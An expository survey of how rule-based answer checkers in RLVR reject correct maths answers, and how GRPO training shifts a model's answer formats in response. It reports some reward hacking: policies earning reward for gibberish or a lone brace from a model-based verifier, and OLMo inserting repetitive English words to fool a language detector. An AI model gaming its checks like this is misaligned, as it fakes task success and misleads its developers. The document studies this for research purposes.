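# Correct answers that automatic checkers reject, and how they shape trained language models

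## Automatic checkers as rewards, and the two ways they can be wrong

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of a language model's answers and returns a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Training then makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The method suits tasks with a definite result, such as mathematics, where the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and programming, where it runs the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in such programs, traces the name to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

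The checking program, or verifier, can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Most verifiers in mathematics are rule-based, which means they use handwritten rules to find the final answer and compare it with the answer key. They seldom accept a wrong answer but fairly often reject a correct one, usually because the rules do not cover the answer's form. For example, a verifier that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2".

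### One problem through the loop

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a trigonometry problem where this happened. The acute angles α and β satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and the task is to find β. The answer key gives β = π/4.

Training begins with a prompt that contains a problem and an instruction to put the final answer in a fixed place, commonly a LaTeX box. The model in training, called the policy, then writes several responses to it. Huang and colleagues sampled eight per problem in their training runs, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen in *DeepSeek-R1*. Because the policy picks its words partly at random, the responses differ in their reasoning and often in their answers.

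Next the checker extracts the content of the box and ignores the rest, so the reward depends only on the final answer, whatever the quality of the working. The method therefore needs problems with short, comparable answers. The DeepSeek team left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

The checker then compares the response with the reference answer. Some checkers do little more than match strings, while others parse the LaTeX and test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal checker as a function that returns 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer given the problem, and 0 otherwise. It treats the problem as an optional input, but the trigonometry example goes wrong without it. Whether 45° and π/4 are the same answer depends on the question. They are the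 same here because the question asks for an angle, but a program given only the two expressions has to compare a number with a degree sign to a bare number. The rule-based verifier in Huang and colleagues' example rejected 45°.

Suppose three of eight responses end in π/4, two end in 45°, and three are wrong. The checker returns three ones and five zeros.

### From rewards to an update

The last step turns those eight numbers into a change in the policy. Most RLVR work does this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or with a close variant. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model of about the same size as the policy to predict how much reward is coming, and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO does without the second model and uses the average reward of the group as its yardstick. Each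 response gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, n is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in the response, and a negative one pushes it down. An advantage further from zero pushes harder, though a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update.

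In the example, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The three accepted responses each get an advantage of +1.29, and the five rejected ones, including the two that ended in 45°, each get −0.77. An error-free checker would have accepted five responses, giving a mean of 0.625 and an advantage of +0.77 for those two. The error therefore reverses the direction of their update.

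When rewards are only 1 or 0, the formula simplifies. If the checker accepts a share p of the group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so an accepted response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one has −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of eight, an accepted response has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one accepted, and 0.38 if seven are accepted. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats dividing by the standard deviation as a source of bias, because it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the responses have the same reward. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but this reduces the weight of hard problems that the policy solves only occasionally, and the policy may learn the most from those problems.

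If all the rewards in a group are the same, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. (The formula itself would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.) This happens when all eight answers are wrong, or when all eight are correct and the checker accepts them. It also happens when all eight are correct but in degrees, because the checker returns eight zeros, the same rewards it gives eight wrong answers.

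*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every group with uniform rewards and keeps sampling problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. This filter was the last in a series of changes to plain GRPO, and adding it took the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. That was the largest gain in the series, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also observes, although the gain from each change might have been different if they had been added in another order.

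### Counting the errors

A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ, for a policy that has written 100 responses, 60 of them correct.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 51 | 9 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong responses | 1 (false positive) | 39 | 40 |
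| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, here 9 of 60, or 15 per cent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 1 of 40, or 2.5 per cent. Recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts, so it is always 1 minus the FNR, here 85 per cent. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 51 of 52, or 98 per cent.

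A developer who read only the accepted responses would find one mistake and might well conclude that the checker works, because the nine correct answers it missed are all among the rejected responses. Real checkers show much the same pattern. Huang and colleagues measured a precision of about 99 per cent or more for three widely used rule-based verifiers, but recall fell as low as 78 per cent on one set of maths problems.

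Precision depends on the policy as well as on the checker. If only 10 of the 100 responses had been correct, the same FNR and FPR would give on average 8.5 correct acceptances and 2.25 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 79 per cent even though the checker had not changed. The share of rejected responses that are correct, which is 9 of 48 in the table, or 19 per cent, is easily confused with the FNR but is a different measure. Xu and colleagues report this share when they say that 38.5 per cent of the responses one checker rejected were correct. Calculating the FNR would also require the number of correct responses that the checker accepted.

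In terms borrowed from logic, a verifier is sound if it accepts no wrong responses (its FPR is zero) and complete if it rejects no correct ones (its FNR is zero). Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rule-based maths checkers are nearly sound because they accept an answer only if some rule establishes that it matches the key, and they reject any answer the rules don't cover.

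All of this depends on a standard of correctness, and most studies use the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this standard is a choice. If the designer wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, and a checker that reads only the final answer is much less sound than it appears.

### Errors that a policy can learn from

An imperfect checker's rewards include its mistakes, so they cannot show on their own how well a policy trained on them is doing. Researchers therefore also track the oracle reward, the reward an error-free verifier would give. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums, where a program can compute every true answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Huang and colleagues had no exact standard for their maths problems, so they used OpenAI's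 language model GPT-4o as a substitute oracle. On a test sample of 1,000 responses, its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In the table, the average reward is 0.52 and the average oracle reward is 0.60. A checker that makes only false negatives can't give an average reward above the average oracle reward. So if the average reward rises above the average oracle reward during training, false positives must outnumber false negatives.

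Such a gap is usually a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the intended task. Huang and colleagues saw it with a model-based verifier they had fine-tuned for the job. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges a response against the reference answer. It is generative if it writes text before its verdict, and discriminative if it outputs only the verdict. After about 450 training steps, the policy was getting reward for answers that consisted of a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish, and the oracle reward later fell steeply.

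A policy can adapt to a checker's error only if the error follows a pattern. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other property of the problem or the response, such as the response's format. The rejection of 45° is systematic, because a checker with no rule for degrees will reject that answer every time.

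Under random error, the FNR and FPR stay fixed throughout training because the errors don't depend on what the policy writes. J = 1 − FPR − FNR is then the fraction of the true difference between right and wrong answers that remains in the reward (0.825 in the table). Under systematic error, the rates can change during training. The policy may drift towards whatever triggers false positives or away from whatever triggers false negatives, so an error rate measured before training may be far from the actual rate by the end.

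### Why DeepSeek chose rules

Before RLVR, reinforcement learning for language models relied mainly on learned reward models, which are trained on human preferences or labels to give each response a numerical score. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two, both for general requests such as writing. The first scores helpfulness. An earlier DeepSeek model, in place of human judges, compared each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference. The second scores safety and was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

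The helpfulness model's score is continuous, so a policy can gain by raising a mediocre response's score slightly, which is impossible when the only scores are 1 and 0. A learned score is also an estimate fitted to examples. It can be too high for a poor response or too low for a good one, and it has no equivalent of a rule-based checker's strict default.

The DeepSeek team used no learned reward model for mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons. The team had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. Even for general requests, the team used preference-based rewards from such models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking. *DAPO*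 also cites reward hacking as its reason for using a rule-based reward.

These reasons concern false positives and cost. They do not address the correct answers that a rule rejects, and those rejections may be harmful. If a correct answer in degrees earns no reward, the policy might just stop using degrees, or it might get worse at problems where degrees are the natural unit. It is also unclear how many wrong verdicts training can tolerate before the finished model suffers, and whether false positives and false negatives differ in this respect. A policy cannot collect reward from a false negative, so a checker whose errors are almost all false negatives should offer far fewer ways to game it than a learned reward model. Experiments are needed to show whether policies game such a checker less or just in a different way.

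## Why rule-based checkers reject correct answers, and how often

A rule-based maths checker typically works in four steps. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing meaningless differences such as extra spaces, parses it into a mathematical expression, and tests whether that expression equals the reference answer. Some checkers skip steps. Huang and colleagues note that the checker supplied with VERL, an open-source training framework, mainly compares strings and cannot parse LaTeX.

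A correct answer has to get through every step to earn a reward, and it can fail at any of them.

### Where a correct answer gets lost

The simplest failure occurs when a response gives the right answer but doesn't put it in a box. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) told their models to put the final result in a LaTeX box, and their checker read the last box in each response. A checker like this has nothing to compare with the answer key if a response ends with "so the answer is 12" and contains no box. Whether this counts as a false negative is debatable, because the answer is right but the response didn't follow the instruction to box it. Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

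Developers have a good reason to insist on the box: although the rule rejects some correct answers, it can keep out many wrong ones that a looser checker would accept. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested progressively stricter checkers on 120 wrong maths responses. A checker that took the first number in the response accepted 100 of them. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer reduced that to 28, and stricter matching of numbers later brought it to zero.

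Normalisation should remove trivial differences between answers, but checkers vary in how many they remove. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) gives examples of a checker accepting an expression but rejecting it when a full stop is added. A stray newline can have the same effect.

A parser needs a grammar for every notation that might appear. If the key gives the solution of an inequality as the interval (3, ∞) and the model writes x > 3, the checker has to identify the two as the same set of numbers. Answers in words are even harder to parse. A LaTeX parser might read "six" as the product of three variables, s, i and x. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The key gives Cₙ⁴, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model gave the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. To match them,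 a checker must parse the key as a binomial coefficient rather than, for example, as a variable called Cₙ raised to the fourth power.

A checker can parse both answers correctly and still fail to match them. Cai and colleagues give a problem about seven islands, each with a one in five chance of holding treasure, and ask for the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer key has 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672. The two are exactly equal, but a checker that accepts only the fraction will reject the decimal.

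Huang and colleagues point out that rule-based checkers also struggle with equivalent answers in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A checker that strips units during normalisation compares 3 with 180 and rejects the match. Stripping units helps when the policy writes "180 minutes" and the key has only "180", but the same rule would also accept "180 hours". A more accurate checker needs rules for converting units, and sometimes the question as well.

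Finally, the answer key may be faulty, and then even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels. On inspection, 16.4 per cent were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence checks had failed.

### Why no set of rules can be complete

Developers can easily close many of these gaps one at a time, adding a rule for full stops, then one for degrees, then one for intervals. But a theorem Daniel Richardson published in 1968 implies that no finite list of rules can close them all if answers may contain rich enough expressions.

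Richardson's theorem covers expressions built from a single variable x, the rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions, which may be nested. It states that no algorithm can decide for every such expression whether it equals zero for all values of x. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so no algorithm can decide equality for all such expressions either.

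The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This lets expressions with sines encode the question of whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm that could always decide whether two expressions are equal could therefore answer that question for every equation, which no algorithm can do.

The theorem rules out a checker that always returns a verdict, never accepts an unequal pair and never rejects an equal one. A checker that meets the first two conditions must therefore reject some equal pairs. Adding rules can let it accept more of these pairs, but never all of them.

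The theorem explains very few rejections in practice. A short program can decide whether any two rational numbers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, are equal, and the same is true of polynomials with rational coefficients. A checker that gets these wrong lacks a rule for them. Time is also a more immediate limit than undecidability. Xin allowed five seconds per comparison, in line with the documented limit for symbolic comparison, and a checker that runs out of time doesn't accept the answer, even if it would have with a longer run.

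One way around the problem is to compare numerical values. Two expressions that differ at some value of x are not equal, while two that agree at a hundred values are very probably, but not certainly, equal. Computers also round their results, so the checker has to accept values that are merely close, which means it is no longer strictly sound.

One of the checkers Xin tested first compares strings, then compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, and finally uses SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. Xin gave it wrong answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by only one part in 10,000. Three other checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

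Overall, the checker with the tolerance accepted 16 per cent of 1,287 off-by-one answers. It accepted all of them when the reference answer was above the threshold and none when it was below. Large reference answers are common in problems that ask for the number of ways to arrange something, where an answer that is off by one is wrong. So a rule-based checker can also produce systematic false positives if one of its rules is too lenient.

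### One count, three percentages

Studies report false negatives as a share of the correct responses (the FNR), of the rejected responses or of all responses. In the invented example of 100 responses above, these shares are 15, 19 and 9 per cent.

The share of rejected responses that are correct depends heavily on how accurate the policy is. Suppose the policy improves until 95 of its 100 responses are correct, while the checker keeps the same FNR of 15 per cent and FPR of 2.5 per cent. The checker will then reject about 14 correct responses and 5 wrong ones on average, so about three quarters of the responses it rejects will be correct.

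### How many correct responses do checkers reject?

Huang and colleagues measured recall, which gives the FNR directly. They took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets used for reinforcement learning in mathematics and collected two responses to each problem, 8,000 in all. The responses came from Qwen2.5 models, which write fairly short solutions, and from models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer.

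GPT-4o agreed closely with the two human annotators on every dataset. The lowest kappa was 0.91, on both Skywork-OR1, a hard maths dataset, and a set of general science questions. The labels therefore look reliable as judgements of whether a response matches the answer key. They can't be used to find errors in the key, because GPT-4o and the humans both assumed it was correct.

The table shows the share of correct responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, that each checker accepted. The averages for the Qwen-Math and Hugging Face checkers cover the four maths columns.

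| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues' headline figure, an average recall of 86 per cent, is for the VERL checker, which rejected 14 per cent of correct maths responses. The other two checkers, which can parse LaTeX, rejected 7 or 8 per cent. Better parsing seems to remove about half of the false negatives on these datasets, although the checkers may differ in other ways.

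Among the maths sets, all three checkers did worst on Skywork-OR1, and they did much worse still on general science. The science questions come from WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as finance, and their answers are more varied and less structured than the maths answers. The VERL checker rejected nearly two thirds of the correct responses to the science questions. Precision stayed at 98 per cent or higher.

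Recall also fell as the models got stronger. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 92 per cent on responses from the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, well below its recall on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving complex problems that weaker ones can't, since the checker often misjudges the answers to those problems. This is plausible, but stronger models might also write their answers in less common forms, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who measures recall on a weak model before training may overestimate the checker's recall on the trained model.

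Cai and colleagues report a smaller count that is harder to interpret. They ran the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. On the same test, a language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong ones.

Cai and colleagues report a false negative rate of 10.4 per cent, which is 52 false negatives out of all 500 responses. The FNR must be higher, because the model did not get every problem right. In the main experiments, the same model scored about 52 per cent on MATH-500 before training. If the checker accepted a similar share in this test, about 260 responses, adding the 52 false negatives gives about 312 correct responses and an FNR of about 17 per cent.

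This count is limited evidence because Cai and colleagues don't say who or what judged the responses to be correct, and because they describe the checker inconsistently. In the islands example they call it an exact-match checker, but in their description of the experiments it tests for numerical equality, which should have accepted 0.028672.

### What 38.5 per cent means

The best-known figure on false negatives comes from Xu and colleagues. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a dataset of more than 250,000 maths problems. They checked the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that is common in training frameworks and can recognise some equivalent LaTeX expressions. They kept the responses that contained a boxed answer but that the checker rejected, about 226,000.

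Xu and colleagues had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, re-examine each rejected response, and counted it as a false negative only if both models labelled it correct. About 87,000 responses, or 38.5 per cent of those rejected, met that standard. The rejected responses covered 95,000 problems, and the checker had rejected at least one correct response for 42 per cent of them.

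Xu and colleagues read a random sample of 200 supposed false negatives and found that 199 were correct (the other lacked part of its solution). This suggests that the two models rarely called a wrong response correct, but it doesn't show how many correct responses they missed. Some misses are likely because both models had to agree that a response was correct, so the true share could be a little higher than 38.5 per cent.

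The 38 per cent figure has been misreported, starting with Xu and colleagues' own abstract, which gives it as the share of "model-generated responses" that are false negatives. It is actually the share of rejected responses. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems come to about a million, so the 87,000 false negatives are about 9 per cent of all responses. If the checker accepted nearly all the responses outside the rejected group, and these were correct, the FNR would be roughly 10 per cent. It would be higher if many of those responses had no box, since the checker would have accepted fewer of them. An FNR of about 10 per cent is in line with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured on maths problems, while one of 38 per cent would be far from it.

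Later papers have repeated the mistake. Cai and colleagues describe the figure correctly in their text but present it as a false-negative rate in a caption. Xin then cites them for "false-negative rates near 38%". Taken literally, that would mean checkers reject more than a third of correct maths answers.

The audit is more useful for identifying causes. Xu and colleagues defined seven types of error with 31 subtypes and used Grok-3-mini to sort the affected problems into them. The most common type was a difference in language, where the answer key or the response contained ordinary words. Formatting differences, such as missing spaces or another style of brackets, were second, and notation differences, such as an interval in place of an inequality, were third. CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, had the highest share of false negatives among rejected responses, at more than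 half.

### Rewriting the answer key

Every study so far required judging which responses were correct, usually with a language model. Xin avoided this by starting from the reference answers. If a program rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, for example by adding a space or turning 1/3 into 12/36, the new version is correct by construction. A checker that rejects it has produced a false negative, and no annotator is needed to confirm it.

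Xin took 2,990 reference answers from existing maths datasets and added 2,000 synthetic ones, mainly because sets and intervals were rare in the datasets. Xin then applied 43 kinds of change to these answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some changes altered the meaning, which is how Xin found the off-by-one error. Two of the checkers were configurations of math-verify, Hugging Face's library for checking maths answers. One, the default, looks for LaTeX, and the other looks for plain expressions.

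| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without synthetic answers | Largest group of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Strings, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 88.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

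Each checker is scored only on the kinds of rewriting it is said to handle, so the inputs are not quite identical, although Xin describes them that way. The totals range from about 23,000 to 31,000. The 41-point gap between the best and worst checkers is too large for this difference to explain in any obvious way, but the exact ranking is less reliable, since the top two change places when the synthetic answers are left out.

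The checker that uses SymPy fails differently from the others. It never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it managed to process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of equivalent rewrites, usually because the parser raised an error. A developer would fix those errors in the parser, whereas wrong rejections call for a change to the comparison rule. If the training program turns a missing verdict into a reward of 0, however, it affects the policy in the same way as a rejection.

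Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94 per cent of its own reference answers, and had blamed LaTeX parsing. Xin attributes most of math-verify's failures to spaces and punctuation, which are much easier to fix. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary language was the leading cause, but they studied whatever a model happened to write, while Xin's main scores leave out text added around an answer because a checker may not be meant to handle it. Xu and colleagues' result is the better guide to which failures are common in practice, while Xin's shows which simple rewrites break a checker.

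For the same reason, none of Xin's percentages is an FNR for a real policy. Xin's program determined how often each kind of rewrite appears in the test, and a real policy might almost never end its answer with a newline. Xin regards the results as a lower bound on the errors found with real responses, because those also vary in ways that the rewrites don't cover. Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the error rate on real responses can be lower. Their Hugging Face checker, also math-verify, rejected between 5 and 12 per cent of one model's correct maths responses, while the library's default configuration rejected 20 per cent of Xin's rewrites. Differences in version or settings may account for part of the gap.

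On equivalent rewrites, the two configurations of the same library, math-verify, gave different verdicts for 49.9 per cent of the pairs. An FNR measured under one configuration may therefore be badly wrong for another, but Xin notes that papers almost never state which one they used.

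## How a rejected form of answer is trained away

A false negative rate (FNR) measures how often a checker rejects correct answers at one point in training. But the policy goes through hundreds of updates, and if the checker rejects one form of answer more often than another, those updates favour the form it accepts more often. The policy can keep getting better at mathematics while it writes its answers in fewer and fewer forms.

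### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose the answer to a problem is 3/8 and the checker has no rule for decimals. Of eight responses, three end in 3/8, three end in 0.375, and two are wrong. The checker accepts only the fractions, but an error-free checker would also accept the decimals.

| Responses | Reward | Advantage | Oracle reward | Advantage from oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fractions | 1 | +1.29 | 1 | +0.58 |
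| 3 decimals | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong answers | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.73 |

The update penalizes correct decimals exactly as much as wrong answers. It also rewards correct fractions more than twice as much as it should, because the checker undercounts correct answers. The two forms end up 2.07 apart when they should be equal.

The model still learns some mathematics from this group. The advantages of the six correct responses add up to +1.55, compared with +3.46 under an error-free checker, so training favors right answers over wrong ones a little under half as strongly as it should.

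Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, the policy may learn the notation the checker accepts faster than it learns the mathematics. A response that ends in 3/8, which the checker accepts, and one that ends in 0.375, which it rejects, may have the same working up to the last line. Over that shared working, the increases and decreases in token probability partly cancel. They don't cancel on the last line, where training makes the fraction more likely and the decimal less likely.

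### How small differences build up

The long-run effect is easy to calculate for a cruder training method than GRPO. In each round, the developer samples many responses, keeps the accepted ones, and trains the policy to reproduce that mixture. Suppose the policy does this perfectly, and the checker accepts every correct answer written as a fraction but only 80 per cent of correct answers written as decimals.

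Each round then multiplies the odds of a fraction against a decimal by 1.0/0.8, or 1.25. Starting from an even split, the share of fractions rises to about 56% after one round, 90% after ten and 99% after twenty.

The checker never rejects more than one decimal in five, but decimals almost disappear. Its false negative rate (FNR) falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent over the first ten rounds, although nobody has improved the checker. A developer who measured only the FNR might think the problem had gone away.

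The calculation assumes the checker's rejections of decimals follow no pattern the policy could learn. If the rejections all came from one recognisable kind of problem, the policy could learn to use fractions for those problems and keep using decimals elsewhere.

If the rounds are very small, the same process becomes a differential equation. Let s be a form's share of all responses, a the rate at which the checker accepts it, and ā the average acceptance rate over all responses, including wrong ones. Then

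ds/dt = s(a − ā)

A form's share of the model's answers grows if the checker accepts that form more often than average and shrinks if the checker accepts it less often. This change follows the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population, with fitness in place of the acceptance rate.

A partly rejected form can grow before it declines, because the average acceptance rate starts low when the policy is weak. Suppose 15 per cent of responses are correct fractions, 15 per cent are correct decimals and 70 per cent are wrong, with the same acceptance rates as before. The average acceptance rate is 27 per cent, below the decimals' 80 per cent, so decimals replace some of the wrong answers. They roughly double, to 31 per cent of responses, and begin to decline only once the average passes 80 per cent. The ratio of fractions to decimals rises throughout. A form that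 the checker always rejects has no early rise, because its acceptance rate is zero, the same as a wrong answer's.

GRPO does not follow this equation exactly, because it clips large updates and divides by the standard deviation, and because changing the probability of one response alters the probability of others. The direction should still be the same. Gupta and Joshi cite an idealised proof that GRPO raises a policy's success rate above that of the starting model, and note that it holds for any binary reward. The proof therefore implies that the checker's acceptance rate rises, whether or not the checker is right.

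Many training recipes restrain this drift with a penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point. The policy then maximises its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The best policy under this rule gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is its expected reward. For two correct forms A and B, this gives

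final odds = starting odds × exp((a_A − a_B)/β)

With acceptance rates of 1.0 and 0.8 and β = 0.1, the factor is e², about 7.4, so an even split between the two forms shifts to 88 to 12, where the penalty stops the drift. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, the factor is about 22,000 and the rejected form almost disappears.

Random rejection does not train away a form of answer. If the checker rejects 20 per cent of correct answers whatever their form, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.8/0.8, and the odds of one form against the other do not change. In the group of eight, a checker that rejected each correct answer with probability one half would accept all three fractions and reject all three decimals in one group out of 64 on average. It would do the reverse equally often, so the effects would cancel out over time.

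Even with an error-free checker, the effects of training on different correct forms of an answer balance only on average. Luck in the sampling can still make one form dominant, much as a gene can take over a small population by chance. Systematic rejection pushes the model in a predictable direction, away from the rejected form.

### Training with a checker that rejects brackets

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a checker consistently rejects one form of answer. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base from Alibaba and OLMo3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The sums had three to six terms and came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems automatically. At this difficulty, both models started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent when trained with an error-free checker.

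Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO. At each step the policy generated four responses to each of 64 sums, and no sum appeared twice. The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box.

Egashira and colleagues chose `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula, as the rejected form because it was the most common formatting pattern when the models trained with an error-free checker. In one run, the checker gave 0 to any correct response that contained this code, and in another, to any that lacked it. They then tested the trained models on 500 new sums, with sixteen responses to each.

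| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B: responses correct | OLMo3-7B: responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Error-free | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers with the bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the bracket | 85.1% | 84.6% |

In three of the four runs with a faulty checker, the policy's final accuracy was within half a point of what it reached with an error-free one. Egashira and colleagues describe this as a delay: the policy first unlearns the form the checker rejects, then learns arithmetic from a reward that is now accurate. They saw the same pattern with an instruction-tuned Qwen model, two other training algorithms, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

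Egashira and colleagues define a delayed run as one that eventually reaches a similar final value to error-free training. OLMo's 84.6 per cent is 8.9 points below the error-free result, which is too large a gap to fit that definition. The model also failed all sixteen attempts on 10 per cent of the sums, compared with 3.8 per cent after error-free training, so it had not just become less consistent.

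The run may have needed more time. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates towards the end of training, so a policy that learns a format first does more of its arithmetic learning with smaller updates. Under a fixed training budget, that delay can become a permanent loss. OLMo also ended well short, at 80.0 per cent, when the checker rejected half of all correct answers at random, so this model may need more accepted answers than Qwen does. The random seed could also explain some of the gap.

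It is odd that this was the harmful run. The bracket is common under error-free training, so a checker that requires it should mostly push the policy towards something it would do anyway. Perhaps OLMo seldom used the bracket at the start and so had few rewards to learn from.

### Rejecting English

Egashira and colleagues also built a far more extreme checker. It gave a score of 0 to any response that langdetect, a Python library for identifying languages, classified as English. Both models normally answered these prompts in English, so the FNR began close to 1. It then fell quickly, and accuracy rose after a longer delay than in the bracket runs. Egashira and colleagues report this result only as a training curve, with no final test score.

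Training could begin only because the checker accepted a few correct responses. In a group of four with one accepted response, that response has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training strongly reinforces even a single chance answer in another language. If the checker had rejected every response in every group, the policy could never have moved away from the rejected form.

Qwen learned to avoid rejection by answering in Chinese. OLMo instead put repetitive English words into its responses, which led langdetect to misclassify them. The checker was meant to reject English, but OLMo's reward depended only on langdetect's output, and causing a misclassification was apparently easier than changing language.

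The checker rewarded OLMo's answers only when the total was right, so the policy had to learn the arithmetic as well as the trick, which otherwise resembles reward hacking. False negatives can therefore lead a policy to write answers strangely without rewarding wrong ones.

That protection can fail if the checker also has false positives. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule that rejected English with one that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The checker rejected responses that met both conditions. Qwen again switched to Chinese, so it hardly ever wrote "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. The change of form caused by the false negatives left OLMo worse off. It collapsed completely, whereas the "Certainly" rule alone had only held it at a lower level.

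These experiments confirm that a policy will abandon a form the checker always rejects. They don't test the slower drift in the earlier calculation, where the checker always accepts one form and accepts another four times in five. Like the checker in that calculation, real checkers often reject a notation on some problems and accept it on others.

### Formats that developers demand

Developers usually state the accepted form in the prompt rather than leave the model to find it by trial and error, and some also reward it separately. In *Guided-RLVR* (2026), the prompt requires the reasoning and the answer to be in separate tags, with all fractions and formulas in LaTeX. Part of the reward is for keeping to the tags, and any text after them is penalized.

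The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has sample code for a reward of this kind. A response earns 1 point if its extracted answer is identical to the key, another 0.3 if the program can find a final answer, and another 0.2 if it contains "Step" or "Therefore", for a maximum of 1.5. If the key has a fraction, a correct decimal earns at most 0.5, the same maximum as a wrong answer.

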